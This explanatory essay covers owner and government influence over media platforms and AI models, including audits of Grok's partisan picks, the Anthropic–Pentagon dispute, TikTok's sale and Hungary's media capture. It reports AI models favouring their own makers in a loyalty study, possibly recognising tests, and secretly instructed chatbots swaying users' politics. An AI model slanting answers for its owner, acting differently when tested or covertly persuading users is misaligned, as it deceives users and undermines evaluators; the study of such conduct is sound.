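Miller (2026) reports in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* that in March 2026 Musk promoted a new version of Grok as "BASED", slang for unafraid of giving offence. Whether it leans right depends on the test used.

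In October, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races. It queried the models through their developer interfaces and told them to name one candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that, excluding refusals and minor candidates, Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97%. By the counts in 林's *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026), Grok recommended a Republican in 66% of all its answers and GPT a Democrat in 75%.

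Few voters would have seen these recommendations, because the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. OpenAI said the test did not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple rewording of the question got the apps to answer in much the same way (Сизов, 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*).

Grok's choices also depended on its sources. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. With search on, 41% of Grok's answers drew on X and 23% on the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group. Someone who owns both a social network and an assistant could therefore influence the assistant through the network. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports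 that the researchers also noticed extra instructions, invisible to users, in some requests to Grok.

OpenAI has no controlling founder, yet its model favoured one party at least as heavily as Musk's did, so a model's political lean does not necessarily come from its owner. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that in June the newspaper asked several models for 30-word answers to political questions. The model behind ChatGPT made almost exclusively left-leaning arguments, and Gemini usually gave both sides. Even Grok made left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Americans who rated the major models available by late summer 2025 had judged Grok the most left-wing, according to Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*. Change over time is a better sign of an owner's influence. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative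 AI inevitable?* reports that Grok was the only one of seven chatbots that had shifted noticeably as politics in Washington changed.

#### The owner's particular interests

A model's general lean to the right could come from its training data or from a wish to please X's users, so a better test of the owner's influence is whether the model favours things he has a personal stake in. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) applies this test to Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, by comparing its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent money got no extra help. Grokipedia made the most liberal politicians sound more liberal and the most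 conservative ones more conservative, which fits a general habit better than an instruction to help Musk's candidates.

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four AI models judge 1,394 pairs of articles. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. They also found that Wikipedia was biased towards socially liberal politicians.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether AI models favour the company that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 news stories, each of which reflected badly on one of the companies, and other AI models scored how favourable each response was. They then calculated how much more favourably a company's own models treated it, after adjusting for how positive each model was in general and how damaging each story was. A score of 1 would mean total loyalty and 0 would mean none.

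| Developer | Who can choose the board | Extra favour towards itself |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Elon Musk | 0.15 |
| Anthropic | A trust elects the majority | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI's nonprofit foundation | 0.04 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | No evidence of any |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | No evidence of any |

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, scored 0.08, and the models of Alibaba, another Chinese developer, showed no such bias. The models of Musk's company had the strongest bias, but founder control does not predict the overall pattern, since the models of the other two founder-controlled companies showed none. Finke and Casper cannot tell whether any company intended the bias, which might instead come from training on favourable internal documents. At each of the four companies whose models were biased, the newest model was the least biased, perhaps because newer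 models are better at recognising a test.

None of these audits measured whether anyone changed their mind. Ground News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* describes a University of Washington experiment which suggests that biased chatbots could change people's views. The researchers gave 299 Democrats and Republicans either an ordinary chatbot or one they had secretly instructed to lean left or right. Members of both parties moved towards the biased chatbot's side after a few messages. However, the questions concerned obscure political topics, on which people are easiest to persuade, and the researchers wrote the biased instructions themselves.

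### Newspapers and television

Musk's purchase of Twitter gives researchers only one case to study. Newspapers and television stations change hands often and on known dates, so researchers can compare them with similar outlets that keep their owners. If national politics rises from 12% to 16% of airtime at stations that get a new owner, and from 12% to 13% at other stations in the same cities, the new owner probably accounts for three of the four percentage points. The rise at the other stations is an estimate of what would have happened without the sale.

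The political scientists Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain used this method to study stations that Sinclair, a broadcaster known for its conservative politics, bought in 2017. Compared with other stations in the same markets, these stations increased the share of their coverage devoted to national politics by about three percentage points, or a quarter, at the expense of local politics, and their coverage moved to the right. They also lost a few viewers, which suggests that Sinclair was not simply giving the audience what it wanted. After Murdoch bought The Wall Street Journal in 2007, the paper ran noticeably more political stories on its front page compared with The New York Times. In France, the billionaire Vincent Bolloré's television channels gave more airtime to guests from the radical right after he took control of them in 2015. These results are consistent with journalists' reports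 of greater pressure where ownership is more concentrated.

Opinions seem to change with coverage, at least to some extent. The political scientist Matthew Levendusky found that a local Sinclair station lowered viewers' approval of President Obama and made them less likely to vote for the Democratic presidential candidate. In Britain, several newspapers that had backed the Conservatives switched to Labour before the 1997 election, the largest being Murdoch's Sun. Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz used a survey that had interviewed the same people over several years to compare these papers' readers with similar non-readers, and estimated that the switch won over between 10% and 25% of the readers. This comes close to measuring the effect of an owner's decision, since The Sun kept the same owner and many of the same readers.

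In a study of American daily newspapers, the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found less influence from owners. Readers' politics explained about a fifth of the differences in papers' slant, while the owner's identity explained far less. This is compatible with the takeover studies because most owners want to sell newspapers and print what their readers like, whereas researchers tend to study takeovers by people like Murdoch and Bolloré because their politics are well known. The takeover studies are evidence that a determined owner can change coverage and some votes, and Gentzkow and Shapiro's work suggests that most owners do not try.

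Musk resembles the determined kind of owner more than the average one. But an owner's influence is harder to measure on X than on television. A television station broadcasts the same programme to everyone, so researchers can record it and compare it with what the station showed before the owner took over. X shows each person a different feed, made up mostly of other people's posts.

### An experiment that would isolate the owner

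To measure an owner's effect on a platform, researchers need a group of users whom the owner's decision did not touch. The company could create one quite easily:

1. Before a change that the owner has requested takes effect, choose users at random and keep them on the old rules.
2. Record what these users and everyone else see.
3. Ask both groups the same questions about politics before the change and several months later.
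4. Do the same for changes that staff request without the owner's involvement.

Comparing the two kinds of change would show whether the owner's requests tilt the feed in a way that ordinary management does not. The trial should include people who are new to the ranked feed, since Gauthier and colleagues found effects only when the algorithm was switched on. It would also need to be large. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 50% to 51% in the share of people who hold an opinion takes about 39,000 people per group, and detecting a five-point rise takes about 1,600 per group. The part of the X experiment that found an effect had about 1,200 people in total, so it could have missed a small effect.

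Users in the two groups would still talk to each other, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Assigning whole cities to the old or the new rules would reduce this problem. The test would show what a change did, but to learn why the owner wanted it, researchers would need the messages in which the owner asked for it.

Twitter ran such a test for years with its 2016 comparison group, but owners have little reason to test their own decisions this way. The Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data but does not require a company to keep some users on its old rules for comparison. Bekavac and Mayer list records that would help in the meantime, including the actual ranking weights, Grok's labelling prompts, and scores for posts that differ in only one feature. Browser extensions can imitate an old feed without the company's help, but only on desktop computers.

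Outsiders could already do most of the work of testing whether Musk's corrections to Grok change users' opinions. They could randomly assign volunteers to use the same model with the system prompt from either before or after a correction, let them ask about politics for a few weeks, and then survey their opinions. This would depend on xAI continuing to publish its prompts accurately and keeping the older models available.

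## Whether government power over platforms is the greater danger

Most remedies for private control give officials more power over platforms, and officials have their own reasons to want to influence what users see. A regulator who can fine a company for harming public debate can also pressure it by hinting at a fine, and one who must approve a merger can ask for something in return. Some people would therefore rather leave platforms under their owners' control, even if there are few owners. Others answer that a government can intimidate or win over one owner more easily than fifty.

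### Owners as a check on the state

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that private wealth protects dissent as long as different people hold economic and political power. A government can jail its critics and pass laws that bind every publisher in the country, while a platform owner can only refuse to publish its critics. If Zuckerberg bans someone from Facebook, that person can still post on X, because Musk has no reason to honour the ban.

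Friedman's example was the Hollywood blacklist. From 1947 the big studios refused to hire people suspected of communism, but some producers kept buying blacklisted writers' scripts under false names, and one of those scripts won Dalton Trumbo an Oscar. The example also poses a problem for Friedman, because the studios began the blacklist after a congressional committee questioned film-makers about their politics. Congress got private companies to punish opinions without passing a law.

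The argument also depends on how many owners there are. Suppose officials want to keep a story off every major platform, and each owner independently gives in with probability *p*. The chance that all *n* owners give in is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 60%, officials would succeed 60% of the time with one owner and about 8% of the time with five.

A single controller may be harder for a government to intimidate, though. Shareholders scared by a presidential threat against Meta cannot remove Zuckerberg. If five weaker owners would each independently give in to pressure to suppress a story 90% of the time, all five would give in 59% of the time. A single controller who gave in half the time would protect the story better.

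### Why one owner may suit a government

The largest owners usually have other businesses, which officials can threaten. On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, Trump suggested saving money by ending the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Within a week Musk had deleted some of his posts about Trump and said that some had gone too far, though he may have regretted them regardless of the threat.

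In 2024, Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered X to block accounts that he accused of attacking democracy, and Musk refused. Moraes froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, to collect X's fines, although X and SpaceX were then separate companies. On 30 August he blocked X throughout Brazil. Musk held out for longer than most chief executives could have, but X eventually complied, and Brazilians regained access on 8 October.

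When a reporter asked Trump in January 2025 whether Meta had loosened its content rules because of his threats, he answered "Probably." Later that month Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts in 2021. Officials can also offer favours. The US government has since supported X's appeal against its EU fine, though it gives reasons of principle for doing so. Because a controller's votes are secure, nobody inside the company can punish the controller for resisting a government or for obliging one.

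### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

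On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March, relying on two statutes.

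Congress requires challenges under one of those statutes to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which disagreed on almost everything.

| | Federal district court, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation, 26 March | Refused to suspend it, 8 April |
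| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it was entitled to one beforehand | Yes, notice and a chance to reply afterwards were enough |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the Pentagon's conduct contradicted its fears about Anthropic. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before he called it a danger. The day after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, an under-secretary emailed the company that a contract was "very close". The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a model after the military had installed it. Gellis and Masnick (2026) report in *supply chain risk* that Lin set the designation aside and issued a permanent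 injunction. A Pentagon official nevertheless said in September that the label still applied, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) stressed that restrictions trained into Claude had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over its use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether it would perform when needed. On free speech, the majority relied on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon gave it more work, and the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed, according to a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the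 statute did not authorise the exclusion.

The statutes' different wording explains part of the conflict. One refers to "any person", which includes a stubborn supplier, and the other to "an adversary", which hardly describes one. The majority's timeline gives fair reason to doubt that Anthropic's opinions alone caused the exclusion. But it does not justify Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company, which Lin found had no basis in the statute she was applying.

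On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

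The government has a serious argument, because elected officials answer to voters for how the military fights and Anthropic's executives do not. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a spokesman said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have done little to restrict the Pentagon, though an under-secretary complained that the military would have had to phone the company for permission to make an exception.

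Anthropic's refusal was a weaker check on the state than its supporters had hoped. Hegseth had told the company that he had plenty of other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban. Having many owners protects speech much better than it limits what a government can buy, because a government needs every owner to give in to bury a story but only one willing supplier to get a surveillance tool. If five suppliers each had an independent 60% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 8% of the time.

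The case is also a poor guide to what an owner like Musk or Zuckerberg would do, since Anthropic has no single controller and a trust elects most of its board.

### TikTok's American business

Under the 2024 law on TikTok, app stores and hosting companies could not serve the app after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance had sold the American business. TikTok went offline for some hours around the deadline. On 20 January Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended that pause four times, although the statute allowed only one 90-day extension, and only if a sale was already well advanced. For a year Apple, Google and Oracle relied on the president's promise not to penalise them for carrying TikTok, and he also had to approve the buyers.

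On 22 January 2026 TikTok's US business passed to a new joint venture. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, hold 15% each. ByteDance has 19.9%, and other investors, including some existing ByteDance shareholders, own the remaining 35.1%. The seven-member board is mostly American and includes TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, and people from all three lead investors.

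ByteDance licenses the recommendation algorithm to the venture, which retrains it on American users' data inside Oracle's cloud and sets the American moderation rules. ByteDance's side keeps advertising and online shopping. The 2024 law bars the two sides from cooperating to run the algorithm, so a licence's compliance is doubtful. But the law leaves that judgment largely to the president, and Trump approved the deal.

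Trump said in September 2025 that he would make TikTok's algorithm "100% MAGA" if he could, then added that everyone would be treated fairly. Days after the handover, users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of immigration agents. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre, and California's governor announced a review. Outsiders cannot inspect the retrained algorithm, so they cannot easily check either the complaint or the company's explanation.

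Congress reasonably feared Chinese influence over TikTok, and no American official now controls its feed. But the forced sale let a president favour particular buyers, and Oracle's Larry Ellison, a Trump ally, is among those who gained. Friedman's argument requires different people to hold economic and political power. The sale left the two powers formally separate but gave the new owners a reason to be grateful to the president.

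### Pressure without an order

Officials can also ask a platform to remove something and leave it to guess what might follow a refusal. In 2021 the Biden White House repeatedly pressed Facebook to act against false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. On 16 July Biden said that platforms were "killing people", and four days later a White House official said the administration was reviewing platforms' legal protection from liability for users' posts. One Facebook executive suggested cooperating because the company had "bigger fish" to fry with the administration, such as a dispute over data transfers from Europe. Facebook tightened its rules in August.

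Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued federal officials over their pressure on platforms to remove posts. In July 2023 a federal judge barred many officials from pressing for the removal of protected speech, and an appeals court narrowed the order but kept its core. The Supreme Court threw out the order in *Murthy v. Missouri* on 26 June 2024, by six votes to three. Justice Barrett's majority opinion held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they had not shown that the officials' pressure had caused the restrictions on their posts or was likely to cause more. Platforms had begun restricting such posts before the pressure started and had their own reasons to do so. Justice Alito, dissenting, thought that at least one plaintiff had shown enough to sue and that the officials' conduct was unconstitutional.

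The Court did not decide whether the White House had unlawfully coerced the platforms. Four weeks earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, it had unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing opinions on their behalf. The rule is clear, but users can rarely prove that coercion affected their own posts. Companies have the evidence but seldom sue, because they would be suing the officials they were trying to please. Zuckerberg waited until August 2024 to say publicly that the pressure had been wrong, and he added that the decisions had been Meta's own.

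Republican officials have used the same method. On 2 October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded it, saying the app endangered the agents. Apple has no controlling shareholder, so companies without one can also give in to government demands.

### The price of a merger

In October 2024 Trump sued CBS over the editing of an interview with Kamala Harris. Many lawyers thought he would lose. CBS's parent, Paramount, was trying to sell itself to the film company Skydance and needed the FCC to approve the transfer of its broadcast licences. Shari Redstone's family company had about 77% of Paramount's votes and stood to gain heavily from the sale. On 1 July 2025 Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle.

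The FCC approved the sale on 24 July by two votes to one. Skydance had promised to have no diversity programmes and to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias at CBS. The FCC and the companies said the lawsuit had played no part in the approval. Their denial is hard to disprove, but the approval itself includes the promises about CBS's news coverage. The law forbids the FCC to censor broadcasters but lets it block a licence transfer that is against the "public interest", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any request.

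Because Redstone controlled the votes, her interest in the sale carried more weight than it would have at a company with scattered shareholders. Presidential approval can also matter to mergers where no one holds such control. Trump endorsed Nexstar's purchase of Tegna on social media in February 2026, and the FCC's chairman quickly re-shared the post, according to The Capitol Forum's *Nexstar/Tegna* (2026). Weeks later, FCC staff waived the ownership cap.

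### Hungary's friendly owners

In media capture, a country's political and business leaders together take over its regulators, public broadcasters and most of its private media to stay in power. Grippo (2026) writes in *Growing threats to media pluralism and to the independence of the media*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, that they do this by seemingly legal means. The standard European example is Hungary under Viktor Orbán, who became prime minister again in 2010.

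Orbán's party used its two-thirds majority in parliament to fill a new media council with its own nominees for nine-year terms. The government placed state advertising mainly with friendly outlets, so independent ones lost money and became cheap to buy. In October 2016 the owner of Népszabadság, the leading opposition newspaper, suddenly closed it, blaming the paper's losses, and within weeks sold the publishing company to a firm linked to Lőrinc Mészáros, a friend of Orbán. In November 2018 the owners of more than 400 outlets donated them to a single foundation. A government decree declared the merger of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review by the competition and media authorities.

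Almost all of these outlets were private, and officials rarely had to ban anything. On paper, Hungary had private owners, an independent regulator and a merger law, but it lacked owners who could risk offending the government. The state also created much of the concentration, so Hungary is better evidence that governments favor concentrated media than that concentration leads to capture.

Orbán still lost the election of April 2026. The winner, Péter Magyar, had become famous through an interview on a YouTube channel and campaigned heavily on Facebook. Two American companies' platforms thus let the opposition reach voters without relying on media owned by Orbán's friends, which is good evidence for Friedman's argument. This was possible because the people who controlled the platforms lived abroad and had little to lose in Hungary. Americans cannot rely on the same protection against their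 own government.

### Designs that limit both

#### Independent regulators

An independent regulator is meant to address the concern that politicians will use every power they have. Grippo's committee calls for regulators that have enough money and staff, give reasons for their decisions, and can have those decisions appealed to an independent body. Long terms are not enough to secure independence, since in Hungary they kept one party's nominees in office for nine years. Splitting appointments between parties, courts and other bodies would work better. American law gives the FCC members from both parties, but its chairman told the Senate in December 2025 that it is not an independent agency. Independence also raises again the question of whom regulators answer to, and courts are only part of the answer.

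#### Court review

Courts checked open punishment fairly well in Anthropic's case. Lin blocked the designation within a month, and even the court that ruled for the Pentagon had to examine its reasons. Courts do much less about quiet pressure, as *Murthy* showed, and a company needs both the money and the will to sue. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling, if it stands, exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon. Most suppliers would see that risk well before any trial.

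#### Published government requests

Publishing government requests deals with quiet pressure more directly. Google and other companies report government demands voluntarily, but X went about two years without a full report after Musk bought it. The EU requires platforms to count formal orders. A stronger rule would require officials themselves to log every request about lawful content and publish it after a short delay, with exceptions for criminal investigations.

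A log of officials' removal requests and the platform's responses would supply the evidence the *Murthy* plaintiffs lacked. If officials flagged 200 posts and the platform removed 120 of them, but removed only 10 of 200 similar posts that nobody had flagged, the requests would probably account for about 110 removals. The log would not reveal cases where an owner guesses what a president wants and does it without being asked.

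#### Rules fixed in advance

Officials have less to trade when the law gives them less discretion. A merger rule based on a fixed audience share gives a president nothing to bargain with, unless the agency can waive it, as the FCC did for Nexstar. The same approach would have suited Anthropic's dispute. Congress could limit autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance by law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used, and neither Hegseth nor Anthropic's chief executive would make the final decision. But fixed rules become outdated, and a legislature that agrees with the executive may not want to write them.

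#### Public alternatives

A public broadcaster or AI service gives people an alternative that no private owner controls. Its independence from the state depends mostly on who sets its budget. In Germany, an independent commission calculates what public broadcasters need. When the state of Saxony-Anhalt blocked an 86-cent rise in the monthly fee, the constitutional court imposed it in August 2021. In the United States, Congress cancelled $1.1 billion of public broadcasting money in July 2025, after Trump had accused the broadcasters of bias. The corporation that distributed the money voted to dissolve itself the following January. Hungary's public television under Orbán mostly repeated the government's views. Grippo's committee wants public media to choose their managers through a process that guarantees independence and includes civil society.

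In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a public open-weight language model, along with details of its training data. A later Swiss government could cut the project's funds but could not alter copies already downloaded, a protection that broadcasting lacks. Apertus is much weaker than the leading commercial models, so few people will switch to it. It may be more useful to schools, courts and public offices, which can run it on their own machines without depending on a company that could change the model's answers, by choice or at a ministry's request.
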